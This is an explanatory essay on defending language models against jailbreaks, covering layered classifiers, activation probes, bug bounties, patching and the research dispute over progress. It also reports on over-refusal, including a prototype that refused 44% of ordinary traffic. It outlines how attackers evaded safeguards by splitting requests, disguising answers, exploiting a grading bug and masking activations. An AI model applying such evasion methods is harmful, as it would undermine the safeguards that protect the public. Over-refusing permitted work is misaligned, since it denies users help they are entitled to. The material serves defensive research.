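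Kolter was judging the marginal risk of 2023 chatbots. He said in the same talk that getting around the safety training of a vastly more capable model might be a problem in itself. In 2025 and 2026, developers declared that some of their models had reached higher risk levels in biology and cybersecurity. These levels reflect how much a model could help someone cause serious damage if its safeguards failed. If a developer believes its model offers substantially more help than a search engine, Kolter's reason for not worrying no longer applies to jailbreaks of that model.

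The declarations are the companies' own judgments about what their models could do, and they do not show that a jailbreak has led to an attack. But they change how to read a test result. A 1% success rate hardly matters if the requests are about hot-wiring cars, but it could matter a great deal if the few successes provide help with a biological weapon. Rando and colleagues similarly warn that rare successful attacks become a significant risk as models grow more capable. The requests that matter most are also a small and specialized group, so an average over hundreds of everyday crimes will not represent them.

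### Testing for the worst case without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who studied small perturbations to either describe a realistic attacker or give a reason other than security for their work. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote that paper and some of the earliest work on adversarial examples, had intended the perturbation bound as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and he hoped a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions trained models directly for the bound and did not seem to carry over. Goodfellow still thought small perturbations were worth studying as basic research into how neural networks fail.

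Carlini and colleagues took this second route in 2023. They optimized inputs that made chatbots produce toxic phrases, which are of little use to a criminal, and chose toxicity mainly because a program can check for it. They thought real attackers could probably use their methods too, but wrote that they were mostly not concerned with any particular practical adversary. They wanted to know whether any input could make the model misbehave. Each such input proves a failure, and the failures found by an attack give a lower bound on a system's worst-case error when nobody can prove an upper bound. They compared their work to studying how a self-driving car copes with the worst possible situation, even if nobody would try to make it crash.

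## Defending a deployed service instead of a single model

Researchers usually test one defense at a time, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can combine several. It can check a request before the model answers, stop an answer partway through, close the account of a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, and repair any of these layers after an attack succeeds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which have holes in different places, so one layer can stop an attack that another misses.

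Three layers of defense that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if the same attacks got past all three. An attacker who can keep trying will search for attacks that get past every layer, so the benefit of adding layers depends on how different their mistakes are.

### The layers in order

An input classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt and can block it. It has to judge the request without seeing the answer. Attackers have got past input classifiers by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text.

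Refusal training is the next layer, and the jailbreaks described so far are ways around it. Anthropic measured how much it adds on a sample of prompts from people paid to attack its system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with refusal training to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and an output classifier brought it down to 0.5%. (The first figure is low because many attackers had reworded their questions so much that even a willing model gave little harmful detail.)

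An activation probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that reads the main model's activations as the model processes text. It needs little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier of four billion parameters. But probes can fail on text unlike their training data, such as very long prompts.

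An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway, regardless of how the user phrased the request. But it can miss an answer in coded language that makes sense only when read with the question.

Account monitoring covers many conversations, so it can detect someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions or sends hundreds of variations of a blocked prompt. It is weak against people who use several accounts or several companies' models, and it may act only after the attacker has an answer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards that companies may use.

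Most of these layers work only if the company hosts the model. Someone who downloads the weights can simply leave out the classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system uses an input classifier and an output classifier, both fine-tuned language models. Their training data come from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid topics such as purifying restricted chemicals but allow topics such as high-school chemistry.

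To make training data for the classifiers, the developers have a language model without refusal training write requests that cover all the rules and then answer them. Programs translate and paraphrase these texts and wrap them in known jailbreaks. Another model generates further attacks from descriptions of jailbreaking techniques. The developers also add harmless text to limit false alarms. To cover a new danger, they edit the rules and generate new data. The procedure resembles adversarial training, except that the developers train the classifiers on the attacks and leave the main model unchanged.

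The output classifier has to judge a reply before it is complete. Let $y$ be 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if not, and let $t_{1:T'}$ be its first $T'$ tokens. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\left(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\right).$$

At every token, the sum penalizes a wrong prediction about the complete reply. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

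Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This example illustrates the reasoning but doesn't measure the risk, because real steps are not independent and an attacker can retry.

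Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It invited 405 people, told them how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of those invited took an active part. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unguarded model's answers.

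None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When Anthropic required similar detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. Anthropic estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour, and a determined criminal might have a stronger incentive.

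Many of the best reports relied on exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others obtained answers that earned points because they were very long. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply, an error that tests of the classifier alone would not have found.

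The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to sell. Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons. This version blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

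Human testers therefore attacked a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. The practical version was tested on a fixed set of attacks. The set included methods missing from the training data and some attacks designed for guarded systems, but nobody adapted the attacks to that version during the test.

### The 2026 successor

Bounty participants later attacked a practical version of the 2025 design. Cunningham and colleagues report that the participants found 13 high-risk flaws, defined as attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions. Participants reported that finding those four took an average of 27 hours each.

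Many of the attacks split up the request or disguised the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but required 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front, which sends only suspicious exchanges on to the heavier one. In the final version, the first stage is a probe. A false alarm from the probe adds some computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developers can make the probe very sensitive.

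Training a probe to score a reply as it appears raises a difficulty. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences, and only one of them may become harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for the shared opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, which is positive when the probe leans toward "harmful", and then weight the loss at each token:

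$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\left(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three points in a harmful exchange, the last point receives 98.7% of the weight, so the probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm.

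The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors are more independent between a probe and a classifier than between two classifiers, and layered defenses need this independence.

The table compares the four designs. It shows added computation relative to the 2025 design, and the last column shows the share of real traffic each system refused.

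| System | Added compute | Attempts by attackers | High-risk flaws | Answered all eight questions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large. If the system in the first row added about as much computation as the 23.7% reported in 2025, the final system would add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%.

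The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours. If that system were no better than the 2025 design, and attempts were independent, attackers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts. The counts also depend on who is attacking. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools.

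The successful attacks often made the model less useful, another case of the jailbreak tax. Two attacks that disguised the request and the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This difference suggests that a better attack might preserve still more of the model's ability.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because criminals and people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that the work informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Their experiments cover only prompts, not replies.

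A simple probe gives every token a score and takes the average. In a very long prompt, a short harmful passage hardly moves that average, just as a long innocent opening can hide a suffix from a plain perplexity filter. This probe missed 99.1% of attacks placed in long prompts. The probe that Google selected for further experiments instead averages over short windows and keeps the highest result. In outline, it computes

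$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for its importance, and the window length $w$ is ten tokens. It missed 3.0% of the attacks in long prompts, even though Google had trained it only on short ones.

The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that Google prompted to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

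| Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a short, ordinary prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a plain attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses a known jailbreak | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses an attack from adaptive red teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did well on known jailbreaks and badly on new ones, so a static attack set would have made it look much safer than it is. The adaptive attacks were fairly weak. Another model rewrote each harmful request once as part of a story, and Kramár and colleagues at Google kept the rewrite if it still produced a harmful answer. They had tried a more elaborate method that learned from its failures, but it did little better. They report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

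Another probe missed only 3.9% of the adaptive attacks, but it flagged 44% of long, ordinary prompts. Google also tried using the probe for clear cases and sending the rest to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors overall than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

In choosing a threshold for its probes, Google counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The reason is that almost all requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags about 50,000 harmless requests. The share of flags that are correct is

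$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.005 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.002,$$

or 0.2%. Cutting the false alarms to 0.05% would raise it to about 2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless request in 100,000.

A service can use such a filter if a flag only stops one reply, since most users lose little. It could not reasonably ban an account or call the police over one flag. Several flags on the same account are stronger evidence. A harmless user would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of getting three or more in 20 requests if false alarms were independent, but they are not, because a chemist or a security engineer asks similar questions all day. Account monitoring is therefore least reliable for honest experts whose requests resemble those of malicious users.

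### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that some attacks will succeed and study how well a developer can block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example.

The researchers took six known jailbreaking methods and gave the defense one successful attack from each. A language model then summarized how each example worked and wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per method. The researchers retrained an input classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on these attacks and harmless prompts.

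Averaged over three models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks from the same methods by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of attacks from altered versions, which it had not seen, by 93.6%. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly rose. Much of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on the six examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variants.

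These are good results for so little data, but the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance. A real attacker would see that a method had stopped working and look for a way around the new filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the procedure might exploit it. They also assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, which may be the hardest part when attacks are rare and false alarms are common.

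### Patching as failure and as routine

In research on image classifiers, a defense has failed if it needs a patch. Its inventors claim that a fixed network resists every change within a perturbation bound, so one successful attack disproves the claim. Retraining the network on that attack doesn't fix the defense, because the attacker also has the new weights and can search for another attack. The Purple Problem experiments showed the same thing for text.

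Patching is routine in computer security because nobody expects a browser or an operating system to be free of flaws. Vendors pay people to report flaws and try to fix them before criminals use them. Someone attacking a hosted model is in a similar position to someone attacking such software, but has the further disadvantage that every attempt goes through the developer's computers, where the developer can record it, learn from it and change the system before the next one.

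Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers a mathematical argument for this approach. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), he proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets around them, though the proof doesn't show how to find it. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continual updates and preparation for quick recovery, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers’ resources".

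A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting the faulty line, while retraining a filter only makes similar attacks less likely to work. Peng and colleagues add that patching suits cases where each failure does little damage. If one answer could enable a catastrophe, a repair the next day is too late. Patching helps more when an attacker needs a jailbroken model for weeks, because the developer then has time to notice. Developers can't patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

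### How much effort an attack takes

If a defense aims to make attacks take more time or money, the amount an attacker needs is more informative than the attack success rate. AISI has measured this for several companies' systems. Its trends report, dated December 18, 2025 in the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The later system took experts more than seven hours and required them to invent a new attack.

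That is a roughly fortyfold increase, though it comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI also reports that it found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Attacks remained easy for many other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, puts the attack time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

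The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies by company. In the transcript of *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies puts it at about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defenses.

A July 2026 test found an even wider gap. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.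 FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling" because it used only basic, public techniques. The result shows that two companies had blocked those techniques, but not how the same models would fare against experts with new ideas. According to a second-hand Russian report, МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that let the model find and exploit flaws in other people's software.

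The measurements support the developers' claim that layers and repairs make attacks harder. Still, seven hours is about one working day for an expert, whereas Vassilev notes that finding unknown flaws in traditional software has often taken the resources of a nation-state. The measured hours leave out some of what a real attacker would have to do, such as replace banned accounts and start again after a patch. But an attacker who only wants an answer can avoid strong defenses at two companies by going to a third with weaker safeguards.

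### The secrecy objection

Rando and colleagues object that defenses of this kind are hard for outsiders to test. Companies keep the details secret and update their systems without announcing it. A researcher whose attack fails may not know which layer stopped it, and one whose attack worked last month may be unable to reproduce it. It is also hard to design an adaptive attack on a defense whose workings are unknown. Rando and colleagues warn that in the past, preventing researchers from examining systems has led to serious security breaches. They accept that layers and secrecy have protected users, but argue that these may come at the expense of understanding how secure the systems really are. (Two of the four, Rando and Carlini, work at Anthropic.)

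The developers reply that publishing every detail would also help attackers. Sharma and colleagues say they left some details out of their paper to protect the system, but they explained the architecture to the bounty participants. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the later system.

This answers part of the objection. Invited experts can test a system hard, but the public learns only what they and the company choose to release. The footnote on the experts who broke Anthropic's third design omits how many there were and how many hours they spent, and AISI's trends report does not name the two systems it compares. FAR.AI's leaderboard names the models and shows that outsiders can measure a whole service without knowing how it works, but its attacks were not designed for any particular company's defenses. A company could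 give vetted researchers a fixed copy of the system and a full description, and let them publish how much effort an attack took once the company had repaired the flaws.

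## The dispute over whether the cycle is repeating

Several researchers who worked on image classifiers have warned that research on language models is repeating the same history. Their warning combines three claims, each of which anyone can compare with the record:

1. Researchers publish defenses after weak tests.
2. Other researchers break those defenses with methods that already existed.
3. Little robustness accumulates from one round to the next.

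On images, the audits confirmed the claims about weak tests and existing methods. The claim about robustness is less well supported, because the best CIFAR-10 score under attack has risen by about 31 points since Mądry's network, although most of that gain came before 2021.

### Four warnings

In October 2023, three months after GCG appeared, Schwinn and colleagues warned of an "impending" arms race over language models. They partly blamed the faulty tests of image defenses on the slow spread of good testing practice, so they listed what a threat model for text should state. Their list covers the developer's standing instructions to the model, the part of the prompt the attacker controls, whether the attacker may also use images or sound, the output the attacker wants, the number of tokens the attacker may change, and whether the attack works on text or on embeddings.

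Details like these can change the result of a test. In the Purple Problem experiments, GCG needed a 300-token suffix to break one retrained model, so a tester who allowed only 100 tokens might have concluded that the defense worked.

In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warned that he expected a repeat of what had happened on images, "but worse". He could check an image defense in two days, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language-model defense. A false claim about an image defense usually lasted only until someone ran a proper attack, whereas one about a language-model defense could stand for years because nobody would be able to disprove it. He advised his audience to choose problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples, since otherwise they would fail.

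Two position papers followed in February 2025. In one, Schwinn and colleagues blamed the field's objectives for the slow progress on image classifiers. Researchers had tried to improve their scores without rigorous, standard tests, and this rewarded improvised defenses that later failed. The paper argues that work on language models needs simpler objectives that others can measure and reproduce.

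The other paper, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), first appeared under a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. By the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they had renamed it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The new title is stronger than the claims in the text. In the abstract, they caution only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", and in the paper they allow that models may be improving against typical attacks.

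### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties and mark which ones affect each of six research areas. Six of the difficulties apply to jailbreaks, including the lack of a formula for harm, the unbounded space of attacks and unannounced updates to commercial models. The seventh, uncertainty about what counts as one item of training data, matters more in other areas.

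The difference between small image classifiers and language models matters a great deal in membership inference, for instance, where an attacker tries to find out whether a model trained on a particular item. The question has a definite answer for a small classifier, and a researcher can retrain the network without the picture and compare. A language model may be able to summarize the plot of a Harry Potter book from Wikipedia without having trained on the book, and retraining the model to check would be impractical.

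Unlearning has changed in a similar way. Researchers once wanted to remove the influence of a single training example, a problem that has exact solutions. Now they want a model to forget a whole subject, such as biological weapons, that is spread across an unknown number of documents. All seven difficulties apply to poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. A proper poisoning experiment requires training a model from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars.

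The paper overstates one case by marking success as hard to define for prompt injection, although it also says that the attacker's goal is often clear and that a tester can measure success directly. More importantly, researchers can make progress on a problem even as it becomes harder. The difficulties the paper lists would make progress slow and hard to see, but they don't prove that there has been none.

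### Weak tests and existing methods

There is strong evidence that tests of language model defenses are weak. Nasr and colleagues report that researchers test most jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses against either a static set of attacks or a general algorithm such as GCG, which they run with little computation and do not adapt to the defense. Nasr's group calls adaptive testing "strictly worse" than it was for adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Tramèr's group found that adaptive testing of image defenses was still rare in 2017, so a comparison with 2020 would be fairer.

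Testing practice has also varied. Neel Jain's group and the SmoothLLM team both tried adaptive attacks in 2023. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It breaks JBShield, a published defense that looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal representations, then rebuilds the approach and tests its own replacement with adaptive attacks. The paper thus covers a full round of attack and defense, which often took several years and two groups of researchers in the work on images.

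The twelve-defense audit deliberately relied on existing methods. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents write new attack programs, also supports the claim. The agents started with a library of more than 30 published attacks and outperformed all of them, mostly by recombining and tuning their parts. New ideas were rare. When an agent started with GCG alone, it did much worse.

Whether a later successful attack counts as a break depends on what the defense originally claimed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests several language-model defenses with a search that writes fluent text and targets the quantity each defense computes. Some of these defenses had originally been tested only against searches for gibberish suffixes, so the paper presents its results as a harder test and not as a correction of the original papers. A defense that stops gibberish but fails against readable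 text may still meet its original claims, though it would be of limited use.

### Whether newer models are harder to break

Rando and colleagues answer several objections, including developers' reports that each new generation of models resists more attacks. They accept that this might generally be true but doubt that current tests can establish it. They also distinguish resistance to average attacks from resistance in the worst case, which they think has barely improved.

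Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks on each of ten harmful requests. On an older model, 40 of the attacks work on each request, and on a newer model only one does. The average success rate falls from 40% to 1%, but the worst-case success rate stays at 100%, because an attacker who tries all 100 attacks gets all ten answers from either model. The newer model is still harder to attack, since an attacker who tries the attacks in random order needs about 50 tries on average to find one that works, compared with 2.5 on the older model.

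Both sides could therefore describe the same two models accurately and still disagree about progress. The extra attempts needed for a successful attack matter little to an image researcher who assumes unlimited attempts, but a great deal to a company that can ban an account after a few blocked requests. Measurements of attacker effort, such as those by the UK's AI Security Institute, show large increases for some subjects.

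*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, has evidence for both views. It tests three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks, and attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the successful attacks adjusted to the model's replies over several attempts.

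The study concludes that these models stand out for resisting misleading framings of a request, but not for resisting search. Sustained automated attacks could still break all of them reliably, and robustness did not rise steadily from one version to the next. Three models from one company are a small sample for judging a trend, but the results fit the distinction between average and worst cases well. They also show how a static attack set could exaggerate the improvement, since the newer models have learned to handle fixed disguises.

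### Whether the field has moved to the real problem

Another objection is that the image-classifier problem looked tidier because it was artificial. Nobody needed a classifier that resists only pixel changes of up to 8/255. Language-model researchers could have set a similar limit, such as allowing only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length, but most chose to study attackers who can write anything. On this view, the problems seem harder now only because researchers stopped simplifying them.

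Rando and colleagues reply, in effect, that a field that can't solve a small, well-defined problem is unlikely to solve a larger, vaguer one. They want researchers to state whether they aim to expose a real security weakness or to advance scientific understanding. Work that exposes a weakness can be valuable even if it defines harm loosely, as long as the danger is clear. For advancing understanding, they think formal sub-problems are more productive.

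The history of image classifiers only partly supports this reply. Robustness to attacks within the perturbation bound did not carry over to attacks outside it, and a solution to a toy problem about text might be just as narrow. The strongest argument for toy problems is that they let researchers see when a method doesn't work, which is often not possible with text.

### Whether layers are enough

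Some researchers would stop trying to make any single model robust and instead combine safeguards until failures are rare enough. Rando and colleagues, who raised the secrecy objection described earlier, also doubt that monitoring a model's internal activations is a general solution, because detectors of adversarial images worked on similar principles and later attacks defeated them.

*Revisiting JBShield* cites direct evidence that an attacker can disguise thousands of a model's activations at once. Bailey and colleagues optimized inputs that produce a harmful answer while making the activations look like those of a harmless conversation. Such an attack needs gradients from the model, so it is a much greater danger to open models than to a hosted service.

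Simple stacks of defenses have not held up especially well either. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that combined circuit breakers with a separate detector. Their method did considerably better than earlier attacks, even though it was not adapted to the defense. Such a stack leaves out much of what a company can do, such as closing accounts and retraining its filters after an attack, so the result is weak evidence about the security of a whole commercial service.

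Later surveys fall between the two camps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that current training methods can offer "bounded rather than absolute robustness" against strong attackers, and it favors layered defenses that developers keep testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says technical progress is still possible through larger-scale adversarial training, new algorithms and better red teaming. But it also reports that red teaming before a model's release regularly misses failures. Companies therefore have to decide how much risk to accept based on partial evidence, and the paper says they need clearer guidance.

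### Whether text is easier to defend

After Carlini's talk, a questioner suggested that there may be fewer ways to attack a sentence than a picture because a sentence has far fewer adjustable parts. Carlini agreed that this might make defense a lot easier. He compared an image with a million continuous values to a text of perhaps a thousand words, each with 100,000 possible tokens.

With 256 brightness levels per value, there are about $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$ such images. A bound of 8/255 leaves at most 17 levels for each value, or about $10^{1{,}230{,}000}$ images. The number of possible texts is

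$$100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}.$$

That is a far smaller number, but still too many for anyone to check. The count also doesn't measure how common the harmful inputs are or how easily an attacker can find one.

Carlini replied that the problem may be easier but the evaluation is much harder, so he would not be able to tell whether someone had solved it. Both effects come from the fact that an attacker can't change a token slightly. This makes gradient descent far less effective, which protects the model against that attack but also deprives the tester of the best available tool.

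In 2023, GCG struggled against perplexity filters, and Schwinn and colleagues took this as a sign that filtering might work better on text than it had on images. Attacks that write readable text then got through. The filters had looked strong partly because the available optimizer was weak, and nobody could have known how much of the result was due to the filters themselves.

### A forecast about outside audits

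In their 2025 paper, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that outsiders would rarely publish papers that break a published defense, because attacks on language models take so many resources. That prediction can now be tested. If they were right, weak defenses would go unchallenged, and the cycle would stall at the stage where a defense appears to work. They also promised a retrospective after a year, around February 2026, but do not appear to have published it by early October.

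So far, the forecast looks wrong about how often such papers would appear. In 2025, Zhan's group attacked eight defenses and Nasr's group attacked twelve. The three image audits of 2017, 2018 and 2020 covered 32 defenses in total, so the pace on language models is at least comparable. *Revisiting JBShield* and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* added more tests in 2026. These counts do not show what share of published defenses anyone has re-tested, and it could be small.

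The forecast was more accurate about cost. Few university groups could match the resources behind the twelve-defense audit, which used company researchers and a public contest. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that its budget did not allow an adaptive attack on one defense. Zhan's group, however, did a useful audit with two agents built on fairly small open models.

AI agents may make audits much easier. *Claudini* proposes that attacks found by such agents become the minimum standard for testing a defense. In its experiments, the agents' best attack succeeded every time in a prompt injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. The agents had access to the model's weights, and the attack only had to make the model output a harmless word.

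Writing a better general attack is still different from working out why a particular defense fails. *Claudini* cites an earlier benchmark in which agents tried to break 75 defenses for image classifiers. Agents broke at most 75% of the defenses written as exercises and 21% of the real ones. The benchmark tested older agents, so current ones might do better. Cheaper automated audits would make the forecast less likely, though the same tools could also help attackers.

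### The proposed remedies

Both position papers recommend smaller and clearer problems. A good toy problem has a fixed goal, a limit on what the attacker may change, and a score that needs no judgment about harm. The Purple Problem, from 2024, had the fixed goal and the score but no strict limit on the attack. *Claudini* comes closer to having all three. Its agents developed attacks to make small open models output ten random tokens, using a fixed suffix length and a fixed amount of computation. A leaderboard ranked the results.

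Since the suffix is longer than the target, the task should have a solution, so if an attack fails, the search algorithm is probably the cause. Carlini's group built test cases by brute force in 2023 because they also wanted to know that a solution existed. The programs developed on random tokens then worked on the prompt injection test, which suggests that progress on a toy problem can carry over to a more realistic attack. Nobody has shown the same for defenses, and in research on images, defense results did not carry over as hoped.

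A related proposal is to study one kind of harm at a time instead of trying to make a model safe in general. Developers have done this to some extent. Anthropic built its practical 2025 classifiers around chemical weapons, and Google built its probes for cyberattacks. They probably did so because of their own risk priorities, not because academics recommended it. A narrower subject is easier to define, but the hardest borderline cases remain. In computer security, for example, attackers and defenders ask some of the same questions.

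Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to use open models, because anyone can repeat a test on weights that do not change. Zhan's group used open models, and both main targets in *Claudini* have public weights. But results on a small open model may be weak evidence about the layered commercial services that most people use.

Shared tests and leaderboards have attracted the most activity, though the field has not agreed on one. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) offers a common toolbox for robustness research and cites the 2025 position paper by Schwinn's group. *SoK* (2026) compares itself with 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and finds that 20 of them judge attacks by success rate alone. It proposes another framework, the Security Cube, which covers more measures, attacks, defenses and models. This broader coverage addresses a real gap, but it is nearly the opposite of what the call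 for simpler objectives recommends.

*EvalSafetyGap* finds that, despite the many frameworks in use, reported reductions in attack success are still not directly comparable because papers use different attacks, models, judges and budgets. Agreeing on a benchmark would not fix the problems with the judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language models used as judges do not reliably measure robustness.

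A single benchmark would also tempt researchers to tailor defenses to it. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues recommended simple benchmarks despite this risk, because attacks were still so inefficient that complicated tests would produce more errors. To check for overfitting, they suggested testing defenses on a new set of harmful requests, much as image researchers had built a second version of ImageNet, a large collection of pictures. A defense that does much worse on the new set has probably been fitted too closely to the old one.

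The field mainly lacks a standard attack comparable to AutoAttack. Limbach and colleagues offer their method as a step toward one. It needs only the target model's replies, and what it learns on some requests and models carries over to others without further training. This transfer would weaken the conclusion by Andriushchenko's group that no single method works on every model, though one preprint is not enough to overturn it. Stephan Günnemann worked on both the preprint and the two warnings by Schwinn's group, so at least part of the response to those warnings has come from the people who issued them.
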